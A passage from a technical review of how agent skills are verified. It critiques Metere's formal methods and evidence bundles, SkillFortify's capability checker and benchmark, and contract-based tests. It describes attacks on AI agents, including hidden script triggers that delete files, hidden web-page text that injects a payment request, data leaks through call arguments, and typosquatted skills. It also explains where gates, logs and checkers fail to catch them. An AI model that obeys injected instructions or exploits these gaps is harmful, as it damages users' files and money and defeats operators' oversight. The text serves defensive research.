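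More runs help only if future inputs resemble the test inputs. Suppose a script deletes files whenever a folder contains `payroll.xlsx`, and no trial corpus has a file with that name. The skill would pass any number of trials, then delete the files of every user who has a payroll spreadsheet with that name. An attacker can choose such a trigger deliberately, and the bound doesn't cover inputs that the trials never sample. Liu and colleagues found dormant triggers in most of the unconfirmed suspects they rechecked, so this is a realistic possibility.

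Metere makes a similar distinction about an 80,000-message stress test of his filters, in which open-source enclawed made no errors. His program generated the adversarial messages from patterns the filters were built to catch. He says the result shows that the filters cover those patterns, not that they generalise to new attacks.

An operator can reduce the problem by varying file names, dates and tasks, and by checking which instructions the trials exercised. *Skill Coverage* (2026) proposes turning the testable parts of a skill's prose into a list of constraints, each with a condition and an expected behaviour, and then checking which ones a run covered. This check is useful even when a run succeeds, because the agent may have completed the task without using most of the skill.

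Listing the instructions in SKILL.md and checking which ones the trials exercised would at least reveal a trial that barely used the skill. It would also draw attention to a harmful instruction, since that instruction would be on the list. A trigger hidden in a script wouldn't be listed, so the trials could cover most of the instructions and still leave an attack in the code untested.

### Tests based on a skill's own contract

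Other researchers test whether a skill does its particular job. They write a contract that states what must be true before the skill runs (preconditions) and afterwards (postconditions). Xia and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which a separate verifier checks the contract against evidence from the run instead of relying on the agent's own report of success. The verifier can return "passed", "failed", "inconclusive" or "verifier error", which is more informative when evidence is missing than having to choose between pass and fail.

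*ContractSkill* (2026) applies this to agents that operate websites. Every step in a skill names a page element, an action, its arguments and an assertion to check afterwards. After the agent types into a field, for example, the verifier checks that the field has the expected value. A separate check determines whether the whole task succeeded. When a step fails, the verifier reports an error code, such as one for a missing page element, so a developer knows where to start repairing the skill.

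Postconditions alone can miss side effects. The sales report may reach the right people even if the script also deletes last year's figures. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), which audits the tools in agent benchmarks, handles this with "frame clauses". These assert that everything outside a tool's advertised effect stays unchanged. For the sales-report skill, a contract might contain:

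- a precondition that the sales folder contains this month's figures;
- a postcondition that `team@example.com` receives one report with the correct totals;
- a frame clause that no existing file changes and no other address receives an email.

If the contract's verifier inspects the test files and mailboxes directly, the two kinds of test give different results:

| Event during the trial | Biconditional criterion | Contract |
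|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes old figures through an approved, logged call | Pass | Fail |
| The report has the wrong totals | Pass | Fail |
| The log contains a false record of a file deletion | Fail | Pass |
| The script reads SSH keys but changes nothing | Pass | Pass |

A contract can therefore catch wrong content and unwanted deletions that the biconditional criterion allows, while the criterion catches errors in the log. An operator would benefit from running both and adding a monitor for file reads, which would cover the last row.

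Somebody has to write a contract for each skill. Xia and colleagues warn that weak criteria provide little assurance, while overly rigid ones may reject valid behaviour. A malicious author could also supply a contract that omits the harmful effect, so the signer should write or at least review it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* records where each clause came from, so a reviewer can distinguish promises in a tool's documentation from rules the auditors added.

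*Skill-V* (2026) reduces the work by generating contracts from the agent's interaction history. A new skill may start with only a description and a procedure, and the agent can use it before any contract exists. Software then uses the history to propose required steps, forbidden behaviours and other observable criteria. It accepts the proposed criteria only if they preserve the skill's stated purpose and the history contains cases that can test them.

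This may work well for improving an agent's own skills, but it is risky for skills written by strangers. The agent uses the skill before anyone has a contract to check it against, and a harmful action that appears regularly in the history could be mistaken for part of the normal procedure. Under Metere's scheme, a skill at that stage would still be unverified.

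## The formal level: the property to be proved and the three methods

Trial runs can miss the script that deletes files when it finds `payroll.xlsx`, but a proof about the script would cover every input. Metere's companion paper proposes three methods for producing such a proof, called A, B and C, and a skill reaches the formal level when it passes all three. (The code he has released uses simplified versions.)

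### Scripts, the model and containment

A skill can affect the world through its scripts or through the tool calls the model makes while following the skill's instructions. Metere analyses the scripts and treats the model as an adversary that may request any tool call at any time. A guarantee that holds under this assumption holds for every model, so an operator who switches models doesn't need a new proof.

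Metere also considered describing the model statistically, which would give the probability of a bad request instead of a worst case. He decided against it, partly because companies with closed models don't release the necessary data.

The property to prove is containment. Let *D* be the declared set. For a session *τ*, let *R*(*τ*) be the capabilities that the model requests in its tool calls, and *S*(*τ*) the capabilities that the skill's scripts use while they run. The skill has containment if

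*R*(*τ*) ∪ *S*(*τ*) ⊆ *D*

for every session *τ* that the runtime admits. A single undeclared effect in a single session breaks it. Using less than the declared set doesn't, and the definition doesn't ask whether the declared set is sensible.

The companion paper applies the methods to a skill called `summarise-fetched-html`, which fetches a web page and summarises it. The manifest declares two capabilities, `net.egress(*.example.com)` and `fs.read(./.cache/)`. The skill's only script, written in Python, downloads the page, saves it in the cache folder and reads it back.

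| Method | What it examines | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The skill's scripts | Could any script have an undeclared effect? | A list of possible effects for each script |
| B | The runtime's dispatch function | Could an undeclared tool call get through? | A type checker's approval |
| C | A description of the runtime and its log | Could a session of limited length contain an unlogged change? | A counterexample, or a certificate that none exists |

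### Method A: what the scripts could do

In Method A, an analyser reads the source code of each script and lists every effect the script could have. It uses abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The analyser works through the program using summaries that each stand for many values, instead of running it on particular values.

Suppose a script builds a file path from `./.cache/`, a page number and `.html`. A trial run might produce `./.cache/7.html`. The analyser records the page number as "any number", so its summary of the path covers every file the script could write this way. The analyser uses text patterns for paths, host patterns for network addresses and ranges for numbers. When it can't be more precise, it records "anything".

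The analysis has four main rules:

1. **System functions.** The analyser looks up each function in a table that translates it into a capability. For example, `requests.get(u)` becomes `net.egress` with the summary of `u`, and `open(p, 'w')` becomes `fs.write.irrev` with the summary of `p`.
2. **Branches.** If the program can take either of two branches, the analyser includes the effects of both.
3. **Loops.** The analyser goes through a loop repeatedly until its summaries stop changing. A loop that writes page 1, page 2 and so on could keep adding paths forever, so the analyser eventually replaces the growing list with a broader pattern. This step is called widening.
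4. **Code it can't follow.** If the script runs text as code, with `eval` or `exec`, the analyser records every possible effect. It does the same when a script starts another program, unless that program is one of the skill's own scripts and the analyser has examined it too.

The output for a script *p* is a set of possible effects, *Ê*(*p*). The skill passes if *Ê*(*p*) ⊆ *D* for every script. Metere's theorem is that the scripts then stay within the declared set on every input:

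actual effects of *p* ⊆ *Ê*(*p*) ⊆ *D*

The first step holds only if the analysis is sound, meaning it never misses an effect, though it may raise false alarms. A script may therefore fail the check because of a delete command in a debugging branch that never runs.

The fourth rule would have caught the presentation-editing skill that two language models classified as safe. The skill contains a command that runs a hidden string as code, and a sound analyser would fail the skill for that command alone, without needing to decode the string.

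The rule also excludes many legitimate skills. A script that calls `git` or a video converter fails because neither program is part of the skill. Metere expects most skills to stay at the tested level and considers the formal level justified for high-impact capabilities such as payments, schema changes and starting processes. However, Method A would reject most scripts that start processes.

Soundness also depends on the table of functions, where errors are easy to make. For example, the entry for `requests.get` records only the original address, but the function follows redirects by default, so a page on `example.com` can send the script to a host that the manifest doesn't list. An analyser that relied on this entry would miss the second contact, and the theorem would no longer apply.

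Metere suggests building Method A on Semgrep, CodeQL or Pyright, which are established tools for analysing code, and sees the table as the main remaining work. Even with these tools, the analysis is sound only if the table has a correct entry for every library function that a script uses, or the analyser assumes the worst about functions without one.

Method A doesn't cover the model's tool calls. It also has nothing to examine in the many skills without scripts, which pass automatically.

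### The undeclared cache write

For the web-page skill, the paper gives this result:

| Effect of the script | In the manifest? |
|---|---|
| `net.egress(*.example.com)` | Yes |
| `fs.read(./.cache/)` | Yes |
| `fs.write.rev(./.cache/)` | No |

The script saves each page before reading it, but the manifest lists only the reading. The operator can add the missing entry or rewrite the script. Metere calls catching such omissions the method's most common practical benefit, since authors change their scripts and forget to update the manifest. That is plausible, given how many undeclared file operations Wu, Li and Liu found on the OpenClaw registry.

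However, the example puts the write in the wrong class under Metere's own rules. His table translates `open(p, 'w')` into an irreversible write, and his first paper counts a write as reversible only if the runtime routes it through the undo buffer. The script in the example writes the file itself, so Method A should report `fs.write.irrev(./.cache/)`, and the skill would still fail after the operator added the reversible entry.

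In a cache folder, the mistake would do little harm, but the entry would list the write as reversible even though the runtime can't restore the old files. For the write to be reversible, the script would have to pass the page to the runtime to save.

### Method B: refusing undeclared calls

The dispatch function is the part of the runtime that receives and executes the model's tool calls. Method B is meant to guarantee that the function never executes an undeclared call.

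It uses refinement types. An ordinary type might specify that a value is an integer, while a refinement type adds a condition, such as an integer between 0 and 255. If a function requires the refined type, the type checker rejects any program that might pass it an integer without first establishing that condition. For a tool-call request *e*, which Metere calls an envelope, the condition is that the capability is in the declared set:

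dispatch : { *e* : Envelope | cap(*e*) ∈ *D* } → Result

The operator first generates this type from the skill's manifest, then runs the type checker on the runtime's source code. Somebody must also confirm that the runtime cannot carry out a tool call without going through dispatch. Metere leaves this to a one-off inspection or a separate analyser. His theorem is that, if both checks succeed, no undeclared call can reach the operating system or an outside service through the runtime, whatever the model requests.

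This helps protect against prompt injection. Suppose a web page contains hidden text telling the agent to send $500 to a stranger. The model may call `pay`, but the web-page skill doesn't declare it, so dispatch blocks the call.

Metere describes an undeclared call as a compile-time error, which is misleading. A type checker runs before the program starts, so it cannot determine which capabilities the model will later request as text. The runtime therefore needs an ordinary check on each request, and the type checker can prove that the code contains no way around that check.

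This matters in practice because of his advice on implementation. He warns that a maintainer may remove a runtime check because the types seem to make it redundant, and he recommends keeping only one of the two. But he also recommends TypeScript as the simplest way to implement Method B, and TypeScript's compiler removes the types before the program runs. If the operator kept the types and removed the runtime check, nothing would stop an undeclared call.

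Everything can be checked in advance if the agent writes a program instead of making calls one at a time. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and Xu, 2026), the agent writes code in Scala 3, where capabilities are variables and the type checker tracks which parts of the program can use them. The checker can also require that code handling classified data have no side effects, which prevents the code from leaking that data. In the paper's experiments, agents could write such code with no significant loss in task performance. But the agent has to work in a particular programming language, while Method B works with ordinary tool calls.

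Method B also has to check the target of each call. If cap(*e*) returned only the name `publish`, a sales-report skill with permission to email its team could email anybody. Metere's gate compares both the capability and the target, and the type must do the same.

Once a script is running, its effects don't pass through dispatch, so Method B can't limit them and the guarantee depends on Method A. Starting the script does require a tool call, but the manifest in the web-page example has no `spawn.proc` or `tool.invoke` entry that would let the model make it, even after the operator adds the cache write. If the example shows the skill's full declared set, Method B would refuse the call.

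### Method C: searching for unlogged changes

Method C checks whether a session could change something without properly recording it in the log, which would violate the biconditional criterion. It uses bounded model checking, which searches all runs up to a fixed length for a violation.

Listing every session is impossible. If the model can request any of three declared capabilities or something undeclared at each step, there are 4^100, or about 1.6 × 10^60, sessions of 100 calls. Method C describes them all in one logical formula and gives it to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a formula true. Metere suggests Z3, a widely used solver.

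The operator supplies the declared set, the summaries of possible arguments from Method A, the gate's rules and a maximum length, *K*. The formula represents a session as a series of calls *e*₁, *e*₂, …, *eₙ*, with *n* ≤ *K*. After each call, it records the state of the world and adds the call and the gate's decision to the log, *L*. A violation is a step *i* at which

worldᵢ ≠ worldᵢ₋₁ and (*eᵢ*, admit) ∉ *L*

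In words, something changed, but the log has no matching admitted call. If the solver finds such a session, it returns the calls as a counterexample. Otherwise, it returns "unsatisfiable", which by Metere's theorem means that no session of up to *K* calls violates the criterion. For the web-page skill, he reports that the search took a few seconds at *K* = 100 and found no counterexample.

He sets *K* to the number of calls the runtime can process before it next compares the log with the observed changes, typically about 100. The search is supposed to rule out short violations before the skill loads, and the live comparison is supposed to catch longer ones, but only after they have happened.

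The formula also covers only half of the criterion. It detects changes without a record but not records without a change, so it would miss a forged record or an approved call that silently did nothing.

Even the half it covers may reveal little about the skill. In Metere's encoding, every call automatically adds an entry to the log, so a violation can occur only if the world changes on a call the gate refused. If the description of the runtime rules this out, the solver will find no violation for any skill. Otherwise, the counterexample points to a fault in the runtime that could affect other skills too.

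The solver also works with a description of the runtime, not its code. If a bug makes the real logger drop a record, the description won't include that bug unless somebody already knows about it. Method C is therefore most useful for testing the design of a gate and its log before anyone builds them.

### What the methods prove together

Metere combines the methods in a composition theorem. If a skill passes all three and the runtime performs its live comparison, then the skill has containment in every session the runtime admits. The core of his proof is that Method B gives *R*(*τ*) ⊆ *D* and Method A gives *S*(*τ*) ⊆ *D*, so their union is within *D*.

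The first step doesn't follow, because *R*(*τ*) contains every capability the model requests, including those in calls that dispatch refuses. When the hidden text on the web page makes the model request a payment, dispatch blocks it. But `pay` is now in *R*(*τ*) and not in *D*, so the skill has violated containment even though the runtime worked correctly. Metere notes that the model may request an undeclared capability whatever the scripts do. Method B controls what happens to such a request but can't stop the model from making it.

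The repair is to count only the calls that the runtime carries out. Let *X*(*τ*) be the capabilities used in those calls. The property then becomes

*X*(*τ*) ∪ *S*(*τ*) ⊆ *D*

Method B establishes that *X*(*τ*) ⊆ *D*, and Method A still covers the scripts. This guarantee is weaker than containment as Metere defines it, but it is what an operator needs, because a refused payment costs nothing.

This is one reading of a brief proof sketch, and Metere doesn't discuss the distinction. The original theorem could also hold if "admitted" meant only sessions in which dispatch refused nothing. But that reading would exclude every session in which the runtime blocked an attack, where the guarantee matters most.

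The repaired theorem also requires the runtime to refuse undeclared calls outright. In the first paper, Metere probably intends them to go through the approval process instead, even at the formal level. If a human approved the $500 payment, the runtime would carry out an undeclared call, so the theorem does not hold for a runtime that uses that approval process.

Another gap is the effects of outside programs that the model starts directly. Suppose a manifest declares `spawn.proc(git)` and the model starts `git`. Method B accepts the call because it is declared, and Method A doesn't examine `git` because it isn't one of the skill's scripts. If `git` then contacts an undeclared host, the contact appears in neither *X*(*τ*) nor *S*(*τ*), and the skill still counts as contained. A manifest that declares a general-purpose shell would allow almost anything this way. An operator could close the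 gap by treating these entries as "every effect", as Method A does when a script starts an outside program, or by running the program in a sandbox that enforces the manifest.

Method C concerns the accuracy of the log. Metere requires it for the formal level, but containment follows from A and B alone.

For a skill without scripts, *S*(*τ*) is empty and the whole guarantee comes from the runtime and the declared set. The proof would therefore be the same for any two such skills with the same manifest entries, even if one tells the agent to email a weekly summary to the declared address and the other tells it to email the customer list there. Both would pass all three methods because none of them examines the instructions, so someone still has to read the instructions even at the highest assurance level.

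### The evidence bundle and the check at load

A formally verified skill comes with four extra files, which Metere calls an evidence bundle:

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| `static.json` | The possible effects of each script, with the analyser's name, version and rules |
| `types.proof` | The type checker's result for the dispatch function |
| `smt.unsat` | The formula from Method C and the solver's certificate |
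| `manifest.attest.json` | A signed statement that the skill is at the formal level, with hashes of the other three files |

The runtime doesn't simply accept these files. After the usual checks on the signature and the signer's authority, it goes through three more steps:

1. It runs Method A again and compares the result with `static.json`.
2. It type-checks the dispatch function again with the current declared set.
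3. It repeats the search from Method C and has an independent program verify the solver's certificate.

The bundle's main advantage over the lower levels is that an operator with a sound analyser can repeat the analysis and catch a false claim about a script's effects. At the tested level, a signer can lie about having run the trials.

The design follows proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997. A producer ships a program with a proof that it obeys certain safety rules, and the user's machine checks the proof before running the program. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) notes that the technique relies on the distinction between finding a proof and checking one. The producer does the hard work of finding the proof, and the user needs only a checker, which can be small enough to audit.

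Metere's bundle only partly has this structure, although he claims that it matches precisely. The solver's certificate has it, as would a proof file from a language such as F\*. But `static.json` stores a result without a proof, so the runtime has to repeat the entire analysis. The user's machine therefore needs the full analyser and its table of functions, and the user has to trust both. Repeating the analysis is safe, but it loses the benefit of a small checker.

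Metere acknowledges that the analyser, type checker and solver may have bugs. The bundle records their versions so that an operator can audit them or substitute verified alternatives. He also assumes that the runtime is correct, but his reference implementation comes with no proof of this.

His rule for a failed check is harder to defend. If any step fails, the runtime lowers the skill to the declared level and logs the reason. (Elsewhere in the paper, a mismatch in Method A stops the skill from loading.) Suppose the fresh analysis finds that a script can delete files, although the manifest doesn't mention deletion. The declared level would still let the skill's listed irreversible calls run without a prompt, and it would remove the live comparison that applies at the formal level. The runtime would then monitor the skill less closely after finding evidence that the manifest was wrong. It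 should refuse the skill or treat it as unverified until somebody examines the failure.

### What remains possible after a proof

Metere lists three kinds of problem that the proof doesn't prevent:

- **Leaks through plain messages.** The model can include a secret in an ordinary reply to the user or in a chat. This requires no capability, so containment holds. He relies on secrecy labels and a filter for sensitive data to catch it.
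- **Timing races.** Somebody else may change or delete a file after the runtime approves a write but before it carries the write out. The log may later reveal the mismatch, but the proof can't prevent it.
- **Coerced approval.** An attacker may pressure or trick an operator into approving a call. If dispatch refuses every undeclared call and approves every declared one automatically, a formally verified skill has no prompts left to exploit. By including this risk, Metere seems to assume that some calls still go to a human, as his first paper allows.

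The paper's abstract instead lists only one remaining problem, the model's freedom to refuse to act, and claims that the biconditional criterion catches this at the end of the session. It can't, because a session in which nothing happens passes the criterion. Refusing to act may make a skill useless, but it doesn't violate containment.

Harm from calls within the declared set is a much larger problem. If a skill is allowed to email the team, a hijacked agent can send the team false figures. If the skill is allowed to make payments up to a limit, the agent can pay the wrong invoice. The proof applies to these calls, but it shows only that the manifest permits them.

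Metere claims that each tool call can leak at most log₂(|*D*| + 1) bits, where |*D*| is the number of declared capabilities. For the web-page skill, which declares three, the limit is two bits, enough to distinguish four options. But the calculation counts only which capability the model chooses and ignores the call's arguments. A web address containing 16 random hexadecimal characters carries 64 bits, and an email can contain an entire document. If an attacker can read the requests arriving at any host under `example.com`, the web-page skill can leak far more than two bits to that attacker in a single call.

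Proofs about individual calls could prevent some of this harm. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, the agent must supply a separate proof for each call it requests, and a component called the Airlock checks it. Each proof refers to a contract and a model of the tool, and must cover every outcome that the tool model allows. The agent can use any method to find the proof.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a related design in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The model proposes an action and its arguments. A small runtime then checks a precondition, executes the action and checks a postcondition. For a payment, the precondition could require an unpaid invoice with the same recipient and amount, a condition that a list of capabilities can't express. Somebody still has to write the right conditions for each action. The precondition matters most for irreversible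 actions, because the postcondition is checked only after the action has been executed.

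## What existing formal checkers verify in practice

A skill can get the "formal" label from a program that does much less than the three proofs require. The released code of Metere's enclawed framework needs no solver, type checker or full program analyser. Bhardwaj's separate checker, SkillFortify, has a soundness theorem, but the theorem covers only the operations the checker extracts from a skill.

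### The three methods in the released code

Metere built enclawed for regulated industries such as finance, health care and defence, where an auditor may well ask what a "formal" label rests on. By default, the code uses a simpler technique for each method:

| Method | Design | Default in the released code |
|---|---|---|
| A | A program analyser works out every effect a script could have | Regular expressions search Python, shell and JavaScript or TypeScript files for known constructs |
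| B | A type checker proves that dispatch never executes an undeclared call | The dispatcher checks each call as it arrives and throws an error if the capability is undeclared |
| C | A solver searches all sessions of about 100 calls | A program lists every session up to a fixed length and checks each one |

Operators can replace each default with a heavier tool, such as CodeQL for Method A or Z3 for Method C. The manifest label is the same either way, so an operator has to open the evidence bundle to find out which analyser ran.

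The defaults' one advantage is that they are easy to audit. They have no outside dependencies, and Metere estimates that an audit would take an afternoon, which isn't realistic for a large solver. However, his web-page example doesn't show what the defaults can do, because it uses Semgrep to find the undeclared cache write and Z3 to do the search.

The simpler version weakens Method B the least, since the runtime needs an ordinary check on each request anyway. The code also tests the dispatcher by trying every capability in the vocabulary and recording which ones the dispatcher refuses. The vocabulary has nine basic capabilities, so this test can cover every name.

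The test can't check every target, because the number of possible hosts and email addresses is unlimited. It also covers only the dispatcher, so someone still has to confirm that no tool call can bypass it.

### When a list of patterns is sound

The theorem for Method A holds only if the analyser never misses an effect. A pattern list reports an effect only when one of its patterns matches. To be sound, it must therefore cover every construct that can have an effect, in every language and library the scripts use, and record an effect at least as broad as the real one.

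How a checker treats code it doesn't recognise matters most. An analyser that parses the whole script can look up each function call in a table and record "every effect" for any function it can't find, so a gap in the table causes a false alarm. A checker that searches for a list of known patterns finds no match in text it doesn't recognise, so a gap in the list lets that text pass.

If the released code finds `eval`, `exec`, `new Function` or a dynamic import, all of which can run code that isn't visible in the file, it records every possible effect and the skill fails. Metere calls the verdict "conservative by construction" for this reason. That description is accurate for the constructs on the list, but it doesn't cover library functions that haven't been added yet.

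Arguments raise a similar problem, because a regular expression can match a host name written out in the script but not one that the script assembles from several variables. To stay sound, the checker has to record "any host" in such cases and fail any script in a language for which it has no patterns. Metere's description of the code doesn't cover either situation.

Checking the evidence again at load time doesn't reveal effects that the patterns missed the first time. The same patterns will miss them again, so the two results will agree. A second analyser with a different design would be a better check.

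### How far the search can go

For Method C, the released code counts all undeclared calls as one option. With *d* declared capabilities, the model therefore has *d* + 1 options at each step, and the number of sessions of *K* calls is

(*d* + 1)^*K*

The number of sessions grows so fast with *K* that a program listing every one can handle only short sessions. The times in this table assume that the program checks a million sessions per second.

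| Declared capabilities (*d*) | Calls (*K*) | Sessions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 65,536 | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 13 | 67 million | 1.1 minutes |
| 3 | 20 | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 3 | 100 | 1.6 × 10^60 | 5 × 10^46 years |
| 10 | 8 | 214 million | 3.6 minutes |

Metere considers full enumeration practical for up to 10 capabilities and 8 calls, which agrees with the table. His example, with three capabilities and 100 calls, is far too large to enumerate, so the result he reports must come from a solver.

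He doesn't state the default length in the released code, so an operator has to check the value of *K* for each skill. The search result includes a hash of the declared set and *K*, so a verifier can confirm that both match. The hash doesn't cover the gate's rules, so a matching hash alone doesn't show that the search used the operator's current rules.

A short search leaves later calls unchecked until the runtime's next live comparison, which Metere expects about every 100 calls. If the search covers only eight calls, it will miss a fault that first appears on the ninth. An operator could have the runtime compare after every eight calls instead. But the search normally starts from a fresh session, so it would then also have to cover every other state in which a new group of eight calls can begin.

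Session length may also matter less than one would expect from these numbers. If the gate decides each call from the manifest alone, with no memory of earlier calls, and handles each of the *d* + 1 options correctly once, it will handle them correctly in a session of any length. Four checks would then be enough for the web-page skill. Longer searches reveal more only if the model of the runtime includes something that changes between calls, such as an undo buffer that can fill up.

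### What the 53 unit tests cover

Metere reports that the released code passes all 53 of its unit tests. The tests check that:

- the patterns match the constructs they are meant to find;
- the dispatcher throws an error for an undeclared capability;
- the search detects a call that ran without a log record, a call that ran although the gate had denied it, and an admitted call without a record;
- a bundle passes with an authorised signer and fails with an unauthorised one;
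- the verifier notices a change to any evidence file, or to the skill after signing.

These tests are sensible and show that the code handles the cases its author thought of, but they don't measure how many effects the patterns miss in other people's scripts. The search tests also don't cover the case of a log record without a matching change, which is the half of the biconditional criterion that Method C's formula omits.

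A more informative test would run a large collection of real scripts in a sandbox, record what each one does, and compare that with the checker's prediction. A single unpredicted effect would prove the patterns unsound. Metere reports no test of this kind. Besides the worked example, the release includes one demonstration skill.

This affects his boldest claim, that the methods "categorically" eliminate six classes of attack, including scripts with undeclared effects and changes that bypass the log. He makes the claim conditional on a sound analyser, a search as long as the interval between live comparisons, and a correct runtime. The default patterns don't establish that the analyser is sound, and a search of eight calls is too short unless the operator shortens the interval. The claim about tampering with evidence files is better supported because it depends mainly on signatures and hashes.

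### SkillFortify's capability levels

SkillFortify doesn't use a list of permitted hosts and folders. It assigns each skill one of four access levels for each of eight resources. The levels are ordered:

NONE ⊑ READ ⊑ WRITE ⊑ ADMIN

Each level includes the ones before it, and ADMIN also lets a skill grant access to others. The resources are the filesystem, network, environment variables, shell, other skills, clipboard, browser and databases.

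Bhardwaj's program analyses a skill in three steps:

1. **Inference.** It looks for signs of access and assigns the lowest level that covers them. A web address implies at least READ for the network, a request that sends data implies WRITE, and a shell command implies WRITE for the shell.
2. **Threat patterns.** It compares the skill with a list of known dangerous patterns, such as a download that goes straight into a shell.
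3. **Comparison.** If the skill declares its capabilities, the program checks that each inferred level is no higher than the declared one.

The soundness theorem guarantees that if the comparison finds no violation, no run of the skill can exceed its declared level for any resource. The proof has the same structure as the one for Method A.

Even if the theorem holds, the levels are coarse. Suppose the sales-report skill declares READ for the filesystem because it has to open the sales folder, but its script also reads the user's SSH keys. Both actions need only READ on the filesystem, so the comparison finds no violation. A threat pattern might still flag the keys, but the theorem doesn't cover that step. Metere's manifest names the folder, which would at least let a checker compare the SSH key path with it.

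The comparison also needs a capability declaration, which many skills lack because the Agent Skills format has no field for one. For those skills, the checker can flag only what matches its threat patterns.

In his account of the implementation, Bhardwaj says the theorem is sound with respect to "the operations it extracts". The checker collects commands, environment variables, web addresses and embedded code blocks from the skill, then analyzes them. It doesn't trace the order in which a program's parts can run. If a script assembles a command at run time or reads a web address from a file, the checker may miss that operation. Bhardwaj considers such an operation outside the theorem's scope rather than a counterexample.

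That is logically correct, but the theorem covers only the operations that the parser found. To know whether the skill stays within its limits, a user also needs to know that the parser found them all, which is the most difficult part of the problem and remains unproven.

In Metere's design, a script that starts an outside program fails unless the analyser has examined that program too. SkillFortify instead records shell access and whatever else it recognises in the command, so it can infer a network level of NONE even when the command starts a program that uses the network.

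Bhardwaj also proves a theorem about a sandbox that would check every action against the declared levels while the skill runs. The current version doesn't include this sandbox, and he presents the theorem as a specification for future work. A user who wants protection during a session needs a separate tool.

### The 540-skill benchmark

Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 program-generated skills, half of them malicious and half harmless. The set contained equal numbers of Claude Code skills, OpenClaw skills and configuration files for Model Context Protocol servers. He counted a skill as flagged if SkillFortify reported any problem of medium severity or higher.

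SkillFortify flagged none of the harmless skills, so its precision was 100%. Its F1 score was 96.15%. Since F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is the share of malicious skills caught, a precision of 1 gives

*R* = F1 / (2 − F1) = 0.9615 / 1.0385 ≈ 0.926

This corresponds to 250 of the 270 malicious skills, with 20 missed:

| Attack type | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency confusion | 0 of 8 | 8 |
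| Typosquatting | 4 of 8 | 4 |
| Prompt injection | 21 of 24 | 3 |
| Data theft over HTTP | 28 of 30 | 2 |
| Data theft over DNS | 17 of 18 | 1 |
| Credential theft | 29 of 30 | 1 |
| Encoded or obfuscated payloads | 25 of 26 | 1 |
| Six other types | 126 of 126 | 0 |

Twelve of SkillFortify's 20 misses were attacks that depend on a skill's name. In dependency confusion, an attacker publishes a skill under the same name as a company's private one, so that an installer fetches the wrong copy. In typosquatting, the name closely resembles that of a popular skill. A checker that reads one skill at a time can't detect either attack reliably, because it needs a list of other skills to compare with. Excluding these two types, SkillFortify caught 246 of 254, or 96.9%.

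SkillFortify missed 14 of the 90 malicious server configurations but only three of the 90 malicious skills in each of the other formats. A configuration file may contain just one command and its arguments, so text patterns have little to match.

The checker raised no false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate is 0% to 1.4%, but this applies only to harmless skills generated in the same way as those tested. Bhardwaj points out that real skills routinely start interpreters and use the network, so a sample of them would be a harder test. He also stresses that the theorem doesn't imply the absence of false alarms, since a sound analysis tends to produce more of them.

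The benchmark doesn't test the theorem either. It measures how often SkillFortify recognises malicious skills, and pattern matching alone was enough to catch all 250. Testing the theorem would require knowing each skill's true capabilities, to check whether any skill passed the comparison and then exceeded its declared levels. The benchmark labels skills only as malicious or harmless.

### The negative result on information flow

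SkillFortify's information-flow rule fired 44 times on the malicious skills, always on skills that its patterns had already flagged. Bhardwaj expected the rule to catch attacks too spread out for any one pattern to match, but it caught none. Without the rule, SkillFortify still caught 250 malicious skills.

The result is weak evidence about information-flow analysis in general, because the rule only checks whether a skill contains both base64 encoding and contact with an outside network address. It doesn't trace data from one to the other, whereas BIV does this for Python. The benchmark also contained no attack with this combination that the patterns missed, so the rule could not improve detection. Bhardwaj reports that the experiment failed to meet its target and acknowledges that he can't tell whether the technique or the test set was the cause.

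The SkillFortify paper reports other limits. The tool can't detect a payload that a skill downloads after the check. The paper doesn't directly compare it with other scanners on the same skills, and each malicious skill in the benchmark uses only one kind of attack, while real attackers may combine several and disguise them.

Less convincingly, he describes the 92.6% detection rate as a lower bound for attacks that a checker can find in a skill's content. That is true within the benchmark, because removing the name-based attacks raises the rate. But the rate could well be lower against real attackers who disguise their skills, since most scanners' detection rates fell when Ji's team disguised known malware.

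### Datalog rules and other formal approaches

Badhe and colleagues list "formal Datalog invariant proving" among the checks that a system can run before it adds a skill to its library, alongside unit tests and static analysis. Datalog is a logic language that consists of facts and rules. A checker translates the skill into facts, then derives everything that follows from them. For the sales-report skill, the facts might be:

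- `reads(report_script, ssh_keys)`
- `secret(ssh_keys)`
- `sends(report_script, mail_server)`

A rule could define a possible leak like this:

`leak(S) :- reads(S, F), secret(F), sends(S, H).`

Under this rule, skill component *S* may leak data if it reads a secret file *F* and sends something to a host *H*. The invariant is that the facts imply no possible leak. Here they imply one, so the skill fails. The rule is cautious, and this could be a false alarm because the script might send only the sales figures, but a reviewer can see exactly which facts led to it.

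A Datalog program of this kind always finishes and derives every conclusion that its facts and rules support, so if it derives no leak, none follows from those facts. But the translation of the skill into facts can be incomplete, and as with a pattern list, missing information then counts as evidence of safety. If the first fact is missing because nobody noticed that the script reads the keys, the program derives no leak and the skill passes.

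Badhe's team also defines a formal rule that an agent may activate a skill only if every tool the skill declares is permitted in the current context. A runtime can check this exactly by comparing two lists. Passing this check shows that the agent may use those tools, but not that the skill will use them for the right purpose.

Other formal work proves properties of the surrounding system. Metere describes Amazon's access-policy language, Cedar, as having a formally verified evaluator, which checks whether a request satisfies a policy. In this respect Cedar is stronger than his own framework, whose runtime he assumes is correct. But Cedar evaluates each request when it arrives, so an operator can't use its proof to determine in advance what a skill's scripts might do.

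The LLMbda Calculus, which Bhardwaj cites as theoretical support for his approach, defines a small programming language for systems that use language models. It proves noninterference, which means that secret inputs can't influence public outputs. That would rule out leaking the SSH keys through a public output, which is a much stronger guarantee than a list of allowed capabilities provides. But the proof applies only to programs written in that language or an equivalent one, so it doesn't cover a SKILL.md file written in English.

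### Why the instructions stay outside the proof

A programming language has a formal semantics, which defines what each statement does. Given the same inputs and the same version of Python, `open("report.txt")` has the same meaning on every machine. The sentence "send the report to the people who need it" has no such definition, so one model might email the sales team and another might also email the customers.

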